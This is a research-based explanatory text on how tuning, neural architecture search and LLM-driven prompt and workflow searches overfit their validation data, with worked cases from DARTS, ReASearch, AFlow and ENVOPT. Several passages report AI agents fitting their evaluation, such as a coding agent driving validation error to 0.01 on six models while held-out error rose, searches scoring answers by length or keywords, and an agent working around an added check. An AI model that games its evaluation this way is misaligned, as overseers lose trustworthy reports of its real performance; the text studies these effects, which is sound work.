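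Nested cross-validation addresses a different problem, which is that selection inflates the reported score. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, runs the search on the rest using an inner cross-validation, and tests the winning configuration on the part set aside. An outer loop repeats this for every part and averages the results. Because each winner is tested on data that its search did not use, selection cannot inflate the average. With ten outer parts, five inner folds and 500 configurations, this takes about 25,000 training runs, ten times as many as tuning once with five-fold cross-validation.

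Nested cross-validation does not improve the settings the search chooses. Each outer round may pick a different configuration, so the average score describes the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration. Cawley and Talbot argue that comparisons of learning methods should measure this, because a method's tuning procedure affects how well it works in practice.

Drawing a new random split for every configuration can improve the choice itself with less computation. Most tuning software keeps the split fixed, reasonably, so that all candidates are evaluated on the same examples. But with a fixed split, the scores of similar configurations tend to have similar errors. If the validation examples happen to suit very deep trees, every configuration with deep trees gets an inflated score, and these configurations can outscore all those near the true optimum.

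Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse the effect of reshuffling. Let ε(λ) be the error in a configuration's score and *K*(λ, λ′) the covariance between the errors of two configurations under a fixed split. For large samples, reshuffling changes it to

$$\text{Cov}\big(\varepsilon(\lambda),\varepsilon(\lambda')\big) = \tau^2 K(\lambda,\lambda') \qquad (\lambda \ne \lambda').$$

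Reshuffling a holdout split multiplies the correlation between configurations' validation errors by τ², which equals the share of data used for validation. With the usual 20 percent, the correlation falls to a fifth, while each score stays as noisy as before. A poor configuration is then more likely to win by chance, but one close to the optimum is also more likely to get a lucky score. The second effect can outweigh the first when many configurations perform almost equally well and their errors are not already strongly correlated. When the best configurations stand out clearly, reshuffling only makes them harder to identify. Reshuffling barely affects cross-validation, because every example is used for validation exactly once however the data is divided.

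In experiments with four learners and random searches of 500 configurations, Nagler and colleagues found that selecting models with reshuffled holdout gave about the same ROC AUC as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth as many training runs. With log loss and small samples, however, reshuffling usually made the results worse.

Schneider and colleagues later analyzed the same data and confirmed that reshuffling helps only in certain settings. Across all metrics and scoring schemes, it slightly increased overtuning. For holdout splits scored by ROC AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23 percent and reduced test regret by about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. In that setting it also raised meta-overfitting by about 5.5 points, because the winner's curse is larger when candidates' errors are less correlated. A developer who reshuffles can therefore end up with a better model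 but a more misleading score, and needs separate data to measure the model's performance.

Other remedies have weaker support. Some researchers reserve an extra set of examples for choosing the final configuration. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who tuned one type of classifier on 118 datasets and found that reserving this set hurt performance because it left less data for the search. Stopping the search early saves computing time. In runs of HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, it also cut the odds of overtuning by about 42 percent and the relative size of overtuning by about 24 percent. Schneider and colleagues still consider the benefit modest, since cross-validation had already made overtuning mild in these runs, and a search that stops too soon can miss better configurations.

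### Preprocessing choices as hidden tuning

Many tuning decisions never appear in a list of hyperparameters. Before training, an analyst must decide how to fill in missing values, whether to cap extreme ones and which features to keep. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these decisions as a hyperparameter. Analysts often try several options by hand and keep whichever gives the best result, without realizing or reporting that they are tuning.

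Suppose an analyst tries every combination of three ways to fill in missing values, two ways to treat extreme values, two scales for the features and four sets of features. That makes 48 versions of the pipeline, even if the learning algorithm runs on its default settings. Reporting the best cross-validation score among them is the same selection an automated search performs, but readers have no record of the other 47 attempts.

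The remedy is to repeat these choices inside every outer round of nested cross-validation. The textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that if the analyst selects features once, before splitting the data, the later splits don't capture how much the selection would vary from sample to sample, so they cannot measure its effect. Sauer and colleagues note that automating the preprocessing steps often takes more programming skill than applied researchers have. A choice made without looking at the data avoids the problem. For example, the team on a palliative care project limited its decision trees to a depth of four in advance so that clinicians could use them.

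Sauer and colleagues also warn against tuning any step that changes what the model predicts, such as converting a continuous outcome into categories. A search that controlled the cut-off between categories could raise its score by making the prediction task easier. Nested cross-validation would not detect this, because the easier task would be just as easy on new data. Even a search that can only change numerical settings could therefore produce a validity gap.

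### Inflated scores without a model of the evaluator

Random search does not use earlier scores to decide what to try next. It could draw all 500 configurations before scoring any, then use the scores only to choose which one to keep. Yet with 500 examples and a holdout split, Schneider and colleagues estimate by regression that the gap between validation and test accuracy is about 3 points for Elastic Net and 5 for CatBoost. Bayesian optimization, which does model the scores, added at most about 0.4 points to the gap in ROC AUC. An inflated score, or even a selected configuration that is worse than the starting version, is therefore not evidence that any part of a system has modelled its evaluator or looked for weaknesses in it.

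## Overfitting the validation score in neural architecture search

Neural architecture search is hyperparameter tuning applied to a network's architecture, meaning its layers and connections. Fully training every candidate takes so much compute that most searches use a substitute score that needs less. Such a search can overfit its validation images, as any hyperparameter tuning can, but it can also find architectures whose substitute scores overestimate their performance after full training.

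### Search spaces, strategies and cheap scores

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search method into three parts, one of which is the search space, the set of architectures the method may return. Usually the search designs only a small block called a cell, and the final network stacks many copies of it. Each connection in the cell applies one operation from a short list, such as a convolution, which uses learned weights to detect local patterns in an image, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged and has no weights to learn.

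The second part is the strategy for choosing candidates, such as random sampling, evolution or gradient descent. The third is the method of scoring them, which largely determines the computing time. According to Li and Talwalkar, fully training one image classifier takes about 4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Stopping weak candidates early reduced the average to 19 minutes, and weight sharing reduced it to 0.8 minutes.

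Weight sharing trains one large network that contains every operation on every connection. To score an architecture, the program switches off the operations that architecture doesn't use and measures validation accuracy with the shared weights. In Li and Talwalkar's version, each small batch of training images updates the weights of one randomly drawn architecture. The program then scores thousands of random architectures this way and trains the best one from scratch. Because the shared weights are a compromise between architectures, they may suit some much better than others.

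In such a search, *S* is an architecture's accuracy in the shared network on the validation images, *E* is its expected accuracy in that network on fresh images, and *V* is its accuracy when trained by itself. *V* is usually well above *E*. This gap does no harm if it is the same for every architecture, but it often varies, and then the shared network ranks them wrongly.

### How much a search can fit the validation images

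Tabular benchmarks make the sampling gap easy to bound. Dong and Yang (2020) trained every architecture in a small search space and published the results as *NAS-Bench-201*, so that later searches could look up scores instead of training networks. Each architecture is defined by a cell with six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. The tables cover three image datasets and include the accuracy after every training epoch (one pass through the training data).

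The benchmark has 25,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 0.19 points, and the ceiling σ√(2 ln *k*) for the best of 15,625 networks is about 0.8 points. For CIFAR-100, which sorts similar images into 100 classes, the benchmark has only 5,000 validation images, and the ceiling at 70 percent accuracy is about 2.8 points.

These ceilings also hold for adaptive searches, because *k* counts every architecture the search could return. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) requires this count when the search depends on the validation data.

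*Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found overfitting of this kind on CIFAR-100. Two evolutionary algorithms reached better validation results than local search, which improves an architecture through small changes. But on the test images, local search was ahead between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, and there was no significant difference by 100,000. The evolutionary algorithms' lead came from overfitting to the validation images, since it disappeared when the same networks were tested on new ones.

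### When the shared network ranks architectures wrongly

Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

*Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) scored 10,000 architectures with a shared network that had trained for 150 epochs, then trained the network for another tenth of an epoch and scored them again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.547, which means about 23 percent of architecture pairs changed order. The validation images were the same both times, so the changes came from noise in the shared weights. This noise belongs to the validity gap because more validation images would not remove it.

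*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared how architectures ranked in a shared network with how they ranked after separate training. The architecture ranked first in the shared network was only about the 15th to 19th best after separate training.

Some of this disagreement would remain even without weight sharing. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the random seed. Tau between the two rankings was 0.48, because the architectures were so similar in quality that random variation in training reordered them. Changing the number of stacked cells gave a tau of 0.54, which matters because many searches use a shallow network and then build a deeper one.

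Scores from short training runs can also rank architectures well. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) scored candidates by training each one briefly, then trained 40 of them for longer. Spearman's rank correlation between the short and long runs was 0.904 for 20 random architectures and 0.734 for 20 that the search favoured. The second correlation may be lower because good architectures differ less from each other, or because the search selected for errors in the short-run score. With 20 architectures in each group, the gap could also be partly chance.

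### Differentiable search step by step

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the choice between operations with a weighted blend, so that gradient descent could adjust the architecture. On each connection, every operation *o* has an adjustable number α*ₒ*, and the connection outputs

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\;o(x).$$

The fractions are positive and add up to 1, so raising one operation's share lowers the others. If α is the full set of these numbers and *w* the network's ordinary weights, the search has a two-level objective:

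$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The inner level fits the weights to the training images, and the outer level picks the blend whose fitted weights do best on the validation images. Solving the inner problem for every change in α would take far too long, so DARTS approximates it with a single training step:

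1. The program computes where one training step would move the weights, *w* − ξ∇*L*<sub>train</sub>, with step size ξ. It then adjusts α to reduce the validation loss at that point.
2. It updates *w* by one step on the training loss.
3. It repeats these two steps, typically for 50 epochs.
4. For each node of an image cell, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares (at most one per source) and deletes the rest.
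5. It discards the learned weights, builds a larger network from the finished cell and trains it from scratch.

The search took 4 GPU days and produced a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 2.76 percent. An earlier evolutionary search reached 2.55 percent but took 3,150 GPU days.

Step 4 creates a gap between what the validation loss measures and the network the search returns. Suppose a connection has settled on 60 percent skip connection and 40 percent convolution. The validation loss is measured on this blend, but the final cell keeps only the skip connection. The objective does not measure how much removing the convolution hurts the network.

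### The collapse of DARTS

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS on four reduced search spaces and three image datasets. In the first three spaces, almost every operation in the CIFAR-10 cells was a skip connection. The fourth space included an operation that replaces its input with random noise. No good search should choose it, but DARTS chose it for five of the cell's eight operations. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 after retraining, in percent, averaged over three runs.

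| Space | Operations available | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Two preselected for each connection | 4.66 | 3.05 |
| S2 | Convolution, skip | 4.42 | 3.41 |
| S3 | Convolution, skip, zero output | 4.12 | 3.71 |
| S4 | Convolution, noise | 6.95 | 4.17 |

The shared network's validation error fell and levelled off normally in all four spaces, so it did not indicate a problem. For a fifth space of only 81 architectures, Zela and colleagues trained every architecture beforehand to find the best. DARTS got close to the best one, then moved to worse architectures from around epoch 40, while the validation error still looked fine. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

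To find a warning sign, Zela and colleagues measured the curvature of the validation loss. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to α, and its largest eigenvalue λ<sub>max</sub> measures how steeply the loss curves in its sharpest direction. Near a minimum α*, moving the blend by δ changes the loss to approximately

$$L(\alpha^*+\delta)\approx L(\alpha^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\;\le\; L(\alpha^*)+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2.$$

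Deleting all but the strongest operations is a large change δ. It should reduce accuracy only a little at a flat minimum, but can reduce it a lot at a sharp one. In the experiments, accuracy never dropped much at this step when curvature was low. Across 24 architectures from S1, λ<sub>max</sub> also had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error after retraining.

The early-stopping rule averages λ<sub>max</sub> over five epochs and compares it with the average five epochs earlier. If the earlier average is less than 0.75 times the new one, meaning that curvature has grown by more than a third, the search stops and returns the earlier architecture. The rule uses no test data, and it lowered the average error in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. Some of the reductions were small relative to the variation between runs, as in S3 on CIFAR-10.

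But high curvature does not always mean a bad architecture. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) added random noise during search and found good architectures even though curvature still rose clearly. A rule based on curvature would have rejected some of them.

Zela and colleagues also made the shared network harder to train by randomly dropping operations. In S4, raising the maximum drop rate from 0 to 0.6 lowered the shared network's validation accuracy from 86.5 to 74.6 percent on average, but raised the accuracy of the retrained architectures from 93.1 to 96.5 percent. Harder training directly explains part of the lower validation accuracy, but a developer who compared the settings by validation accuracy would have picked the one that produced the least accurate architectures.

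Liu and colleagues developed DARTS on CIFAR-10 with the original search space. In that setting, stronger regularization (constraints on how closely the weights can fit the training data) made almost no difference, with errors of 2.95 and 2.91 percent. When Zela and colleagues changed only the dataset, to CIFAR-100, stronger regularization lowered the error from 20.58 to 18.01 percent.

### Which gap the skip connections exploit

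Zela and colleagues describe the collapse as overfitting to the validation set. But their comparison changes both the images and the network, because they measure validation error on the shared network and test error on a retrained architecture. Scoring the same shared network on new images would separate the two effects.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, report that a DARTS shared network scored 88.44 percent on CIFAR-10 test images. The shared networks in S1 to S3 scored 87 to 89 percent on validation images. The comparison is only suggestive because the results come from different experiments, but it shows no sign of a large sampling gap.

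Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing only how DARTS picks the final cell. Their method takes the finished shared network and, on one connection at a time, removes each operation in turn and measures how much validation accuracy falls. It keeps the operation whose removal lowers accuracy the most, then briefly retrains the shared network before moving to the next connection. This reduced the average test error on the original search space from 3.00 to 2.61 percent. The shared network and the validation images could therefore identify a better architecture, but the blend's shares indicated it poorly. In S2, the skip connection had the larger share on 12 of 14 connections, yet on half of the connections the network did better if it kept the convolution.

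They also explain why a good shared network would favour skip connections. Successive connections in a cell all refine an estimate of the same features. The input to a connection already combines several earlier operations, so it tends to be closer to those features than the output of one new convolution. The best blend therefore gives more weight to the skip connection, which passes the input through unchanged. As evidence that the connections refine the same features, they swapped connections in each cell of a trained shared network, and accuracy fell only from 88.4 to 81.1 percent. Swapping layers in VGG, an older design whose layers each compute something new, reduced accuracy from 92.7 to 9.8 percent.

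*Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) gives another explanation. Networks with more skip connections learn faster, so increasing their share reduces the validation loss sooner. Neither explanation depends on peculiarities of the validation set, so both predict a bias towards skip connections on fresh images too.

*DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) replaced the validation loss with an estimate of the marginal likelihood, a measure of model fit that needs only training data. With a deeper shared network, ordinary DARTS chose skip connections for up to 16 of 16 operations, while the new method chose a moderate number. This result is consistent with the overfitting explanation, but the method changed both the scoring rule and the data, so we can't tell which of the two caused the collapse. Overall, the evidence points mainly to a validity gap,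 which the search exploits by choosing skip connections.

### Comparisons with random search

Early papers on architecture search often compared their methods with very weak random baselines. On CIFAR-10, the baseline for DARTS was a random search of 24 architectures, and the baseline for another leading method was a single random architecture. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. On CIFAR-10, random search with weight sharing had an average error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for DARTS in their rerun. Six independent runs of the random search averaged 2.92 percent.

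The CIFAR-10 comparison is flawed because Li and Talwalkar used test images to select architectures for random search. On Penn Treebank, a text benchmark, they used validation data for selection. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.9 (lower perplexity means better next-word prediction). A second run of random search reached 56.5, so the first may have beaten DARTS by luck.

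Zela and colleagues later found that random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on all three datasets in their reduced search spaces S1 to S3. Like DARTS, random search uses a shared network, but it does not push the blend of operations towards skip connections. It lost to DARTS on all three datasets in S4, so random sampling does not protect against the problem in every space.

Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods on five image datasets with the average random architecture from each method's own search space. They reported the relative improvement, 100 × (*A*<sub>search</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>)/*A*<sub>random</sub>, where *A* is test accuracy. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than random sampling. The relative improvement ranged from −3.44 to 2.87 percent, and only PDARTS beat random sampling on every dataset.

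"NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard" also reports results for 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, trained on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 97.03 percent, the worst 96.18 and the best 97.56. Switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate changed accuracy by more than 3 points. A search could therefore produce an excellent result because its designers chose a good space and training recipe. These comparisons show how little of a final accuracy figure may be due to the search, though they don't measure either gap.

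### Searches in which a language model proposes architectures

Most of this evidence is from 2018 to 2021, and newer searches work differently. *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) had a language model write architectures from prompts containing example networks. It produced 1,900 architectures across seven benchmarks, and its main lessons are about the number of examples in the prompt and lightweight checks on the output. *LM-Searcher* (2025) encodes architectures as numbers so that one language model can search across different tasks.

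These results concern how well language models propose architectures, and do not establish how much a winner's score drops on new images or how often a low-compute score leads to the wrong winner. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still calls random search a strong baseline that often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. It attributes this to only a few settings usually mattering, which is a general argument about tuning and not a measurement of the newer searches.

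Training each proposed network separately removes the errors from weight sharing, but the winner's curse remains. Ranking errors also remain if training is cut short to save money. A language model trained on papers about an old benchmark such as CIFAR-10 may also suggest architectures that researchers had already selected using the benchmark's test images, so those images would no longer be a fully independent check.

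## Prompt and workflow searches that fit their development tasks

When a language model writes the candidates, an outer search can try new prompts, workflow code or whole research programs. Three features of these searches widen the sampling gap. They often score candidates on a few dozen tasks, whereas an architecture search has thousands of images. Their scores vary from run to run. A candidate can also contain hints about particular search tasks, written in plain words.

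### Few tasks and noisy runs

Search sets are small mainly because runs are expensive. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, a study of AI agents that operate a desktop computer, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running GPT-5.4 once through a benchmark of long tasks at about $4,000.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies a pipeline that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Two tuned versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples they differed by 8.34 points, or ten examples. With only 24 examples and two-thirds accuracy, the standard error is 9.6 points, so a tie is almost no evidence about which version is better. Choosing better among the prompts could have had only a limited benefit, because the original and every alternative got the same 49 of the 120 held-out examples wrong.

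The second source of noise is the model itself, which may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the pipeline solves example *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the search scores *n* randomly drawn examples *r* times each. The variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{r}\right].$$

The first term reflects which examples happen to be in the search set, and the second reflects random variation between runs. Repeating the runs shrinks only the second. For 45 problems with an average success rate of 50 percent and two terms of equal size when *r* = 1, the standard error is 7.5 points with one run per problem and 5.8 with five, and more runs cannot bring it below 5.3. Comparisons between two prompts on the same problems are usually more precise, because some of the random variation is common to both prompts.

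Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, saw this run-to-run noise in ReASearch, where a language model controls the whole search, including what to test and when to go back. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the model rescored its best prompt on the validation set, and the score fell by 4.2 points. Some drop is normal because of the winner's curse. The model then wrote that it should trust only consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points.

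### How a general instruction becomes a trick

Suppose the company from the earlier example lets a language model rewrite its prompt after reading the questions the pipeline got wrong, along with the right answers. Here is an invented sequence of prompts, with scores in percent:

| Instruction in the prompt | 200 search questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer from the passages." | 71 | 70 |
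| Adds: "If two passages disagree, use the newer one." | 75 | 74 |
| Changes this to: "If two passages disagree, use the one from 2025." | 77 | 72 |
| Adds: "The hotel limit is 180 euros." | 79 | 71 |

The second prompt gives advice that works on most questions. The third fixes four questions in the search set where the newest passage was an unapproved draft from 2026, but it makes the pipeline ignore rules that did change in 2026. The fourth fixes four questions about Paris hotels but gives the wrong answer for every other city. Each question is worth half a point, so the last two edits each gain 2 points on the search set, and the search keeps the worst of the three rewrites.

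A reader would spot the hotel rule immediately, which is an advantage of written rules over a neural network's weights. The 2025 rule is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary advice. Whether either rule is a trick also depends on what the pipeline will be used for. If employees only ever ask about Paris, the hotel rule is useful knowledge.

*BayesPO* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Its method tunes a prompt on six examples by reducing a training quantity called energy. On a task named Membership, energy fell from 324 to 147, but test accuracy also fell, from 81 to 49 percent. The search had added a limit on answer length to the prompt, which probably suited the six examples. On two other tasks, energy fell and accuracy rose, from 10 to 63 percent on one and from 8 to 34 percent on the other. These are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often a search on six examples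 goes wrong.

For the task that rose from 8 to 34 percent, the new prompt had a more explicit instruction to type "same". That instruction looks at least as narrow as the length limit, but it helped because the test questions also called for that wording.

Li and colleagues describe a similar gain on HotpotQA, where the scorer accepts an answer only if it matches the reference after minor clean-up. Of 126 failures that ReASearch examined, 57 involved answers that were too wordy, such as "No, only Terence Fisher was a British film director" when the reference answer was "no". Telling the model to answer with the shortest possible phrase brought accuracy to 66 percent. The gain also appears on new questions from the same benchmark, so it is not overfitting. But part of it is a validity gap for a user who would have been happy with the full sentence.

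Copying examples into the prompt is the crudest way to fit a search set. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out that a search that sees its successes and failures could do this, either verbatim or in paraphrase, so the paper examines verbatim overlap. A check for copied text would not catch a length limit like the one in the Membership prompt.

### How much of a prompt's gain survives

Most prompt searches with a proper held-out set still show a real improvement. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* covers 19 searches, 17 of which returned an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to new examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gain was almost the same on validation (2.9 points) and test (2.6). On the other benchmarks, it fell from 15.0 points to 8.9.

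The search also used the validation examples for feedback, so validation scores reflect direct fitting as well as selection of the best-scoring prompt. Even so, few prompts did harm. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the 17 cases. Nine of those 12 prompts also raised test accuracy, and the other three each got one fewer test example right.

A stricter test uses tasks on new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) searched on 24 tasks, then tested the winner on 500 tasks from 254 topics that were not used in the search. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing the winner with a small sample and a noisy model judge. Memorized details about the search topics can't explain an improvement on unrelated topics, but a prompt that fits the judge's biases could.

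*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tests what validation contributes to such searches by comparing a version that always accepts the latest rewrite with one that uses validation scores to decide. Validation clearly helped when the search generated five variants to choose from (*p* = 0.0014). With one variant, where validation can only block a bad rewrite, the paper found no significant benefit (*p* = 0.44). This doesn't prove that blocking is useless, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt. Choosing among more variants also increases the winner's curse, so it inflates the selected prompt's score as well as improving the prompt.

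### The unvalidated AIME prompt

The AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Li and colleagues used 45 problems from 2022 to 2024 for training, another 45 for validation and the 30 problems from 2025 for testing. GPT-4.1 mini attempted the problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the search.

Sonnet first added hints for particular kinds of mathematics. Training accuracy rose from 60 to 66.7 percent, but validation accuracy was 50.2 percent, compared with 51.1 for the original prompt. Sonnet recorded that such additions hurt generalization and spent the rest of the run simplifying. The evidence of harm was weak, since the validation scores differ by only two correct answers out of 225 attempts each. The lack of any improvement on validation is more telling, though the training gain was only three problems out of 45.

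After 16 candidates, the simple original prompt still had one of the highest validation scores. Sonnet then wrote one more prompt, which combined parts of the candidate that had done best in training with a few corrections, and submitted it without validating it. That prompt scored 52.0 percent on the test, while the prompt with the highest validation score got 49.3 percent.

Li and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than the validation scores. But the scores on 30 problems, with five runs each, correspond to 78 and 74 correct attempts out of 150, and a difference of four is too small to show that an agent's judgement beats validation. The case is better evidence that 45 validation problems could not separate prompts of similar quality.

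They also showed Sonnet its results on individual validation problems, instead of only the average it normally saw. AIME test accuracy fell from 52 to around 50 percent, which they call clear overfitting. The drop fits the theory that more feedback allows more fitting, but it is also small, about three attempts per 150.

### A task-selection method that fitted six models

Another case comes from a search over analysis code. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to shorten benchmarks by finding a subset of tasks on which an AI model's score would be close to its score on the full set. In an appendix, they describe letting a coding agent develop the selection method. They gave it the results of six models on 107 tasks from OSWorld2, a benchmark of desktop work. Each trial had four steps:

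1. The agent wrote a method that picked 32 tasks and used a model's scores on them to predict its score on the full set.
2. A program fitted the method to five of the models and measured the prediction error on the sixth, repeating this until it had left out each model once.
3. The agent received the validation error and used it to revise the method.
4. The researchers separately fitted the method to all six models and measured its error on a seventh, whose results they withheld from the agent.

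Across 34 methods, validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. Error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00.

Repeatedly revising the method with the same six models can overfit it to them, even when one model is left out at a time. Cawley and Talbot found this flaw in cross-validation scores. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so some subsets will match those six models almost perfectly without representing the full benchmark.

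Trying 34 ordinary methods is unlikely to produce an error of 0.01 by luck. The measure averages absolute errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel, and the method must have predicted all six models almost exactly. The agent also had those models' results and could have tested ideas on them privately, in which case the search was larger than 34 methods.

The seventh model was harder to predict from the start. Its error was 1.47 points above the validation error at first and 3.99 points above it by the end. This increase of about 2.5 points is the best measure of overfitting here. The rise from 3.90 to 4.00 doesn't show that the method became worse, because only one model was withheld and a different one might have shown a small improvement.

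The method that Aggarwal and colleagues finally adopted for the benchmark is simpler. It chooses tasks whose pattern of scores resembles that of the full set. On an earlier version of the benchmark, its average error on left-out models was 2.16 points with 50 tasks, compared with 4.02 for random selection balanced by difficulty. The result at 50 was probably lucky, because there were only nine models to test on and the method's error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. The claim that the subset preserves the models' ranking is better supported, because Aggarwal and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 at all three sizes.

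### Programs that fit a few examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A search can write a program for each puzzle and score it on the example pairs, which serve as a very small search set. Li and colleagues compared ReASearch with AdaEvolve, an earlier search program:

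| Search and model | Accuracy on example pairs (%) | Accuracy on test grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve, GPT-5 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| AdaEvolve, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| ReASearch, GPT-5 | 35.0 | 11.7 |
| ReASearch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 50.0 |

Every search lost a large part of its accuracy on the test grids. With so few pairs, a wrong rule can match most of the data available to the search. In one puzzle, the rule was left-right symmetry. AdaEvolve's best program tried three kinds of symmetry and used whichever preserved the most cells. It got 99.5 percent of the cells right but solved only two of the four examples exactly, because it sometimes used the wrong kind of symmetry.

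ReASearch with Sonnet had the largest gap, 35 points, and by far the best test accuracy. A developer who picked the search with the smallest gap would have chosen AdaEvolve with Sonnet, which solved a quarter as many test grids.

Li and colleagues also searched over model-training code for a Kaggle competition on predicting cryptocurrency prices. In 15 experiments, ReASearch raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes on the private test data from 0.095 to 0.111, enough to move from 36th to 6th place. So a short search over research code can produce gains that hold on hidden data. But we can't tell from one competition how often that happens, and a search has little opportunity to overfit in 15 experiments.

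### Leakage between rounds of one search

A held-out set can fail to reveal overfitting if it is closely related to the search set. This is a particular risk in workflow searches because each candidate is usually an edit of an earlier one.

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, studied searches by AFlow, a program that builds workflows from several language-model calls. In each round, AFlow picks one of its four best workflows, has a language model edit the code and prompts, and scores the result on 20 puzzles. Cadet and colleagues completed 1,701 searches of 20 rounds and kept 28,568 working candidates, most of which an ordinary search would throw away. They then had an AI agent look for design features that predict a workflow's score.

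If the workflow from round 11 went into the training data and its lightly edited copy from round 12 went into the test data, a predictor could do well by recognizing the shared code, without learning anything about good design. Cadet and colleagues therefore put all 20 rounds of a search into the same part of the data. They also removed search labels and round numbers, which the agent could have used as shortcuts. These were precautions, and they did not measure how much leakage a random split would have caused.

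Several findings from the training searches also appeared in the held-out searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, workflows whose model calls wrote to a shared document scored higher than workflows without one, by a median of 0.072 in the training searches and 0.135 in the held-out searches. Workflows with longer prompts also scored higher in both sets, so prompt length alone is a poor sign of overfitting.

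The training and held-out searches still overlapped, because every search used the same 20 puzzles for each puzzle type and difficulty level. A design that happened to suit those puzzles would look good in both. The held-out results show that the findings apply to new searches, but showing that they apply more widely would require new puzzles, which the puzzle generators could easily supply.

### Flaws that last for several steps

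A search can reduce the risk of overfitting to its development tasks by using new tasks at every step. *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of training tasks at each step of a search that edits the agent's surroundings, such as the files it reads and the tools it can call, without changing the agent itself. It uses a separate validation set to decide when to stop and a test set to measure the final result.

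On a repository for the Bleve search library, the automated search added a check in its second step that rejected any bug fix containing a particular piece of code. This saved time on that step's tasks. In the third step, the check rejected some correct fixes, and the agent wasted time getting around it. Nothing would have exposed the problem if the automated search had kept using the first group of tasks.

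New tasks did not expose every flaw so quickly. On a set of data-engineering tasks, the first step added a tool that split database commands at each semicolon, which broke any command with a semicolon inside quoted text. Nobody caught this for four steps. The agent couldn't tell that the tool had corrupted its command, so it treated its own work as faulty and used tokens rebuilding it.

The splitter was a bug that worsened the score, but the search kept it along with edits that improved the score. The search judged each version by its total cost and success rate, so a harmful edit could stay as long as the useful ones outweighed it. A good held-out score for the whole pipeline therefore doesn't show that every part helps.

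Another problem was that the search had no correct answers for its training tasks. On a set of office tasks, it sometimes judged answers by length or keywords, which often hurt performance on held-out tasks. The researchers noticed this in the validation results and rewrote the search's instructions. This was a sensible fix, but it made the validation set part of the search, so only the test set remained independent.

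Li and colleagues also found an early sign of whether a step would generalize. Steps that cut costs by more than 30 percent on a larger share of their training tasks tended to save more on the validation set, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.82 on three benchmarks. Each correlation is based on at most six steps, but the pattern is plausible because savings spread over many tasks are less likely to come from a trick that fits only a few.

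### Transfer to other models

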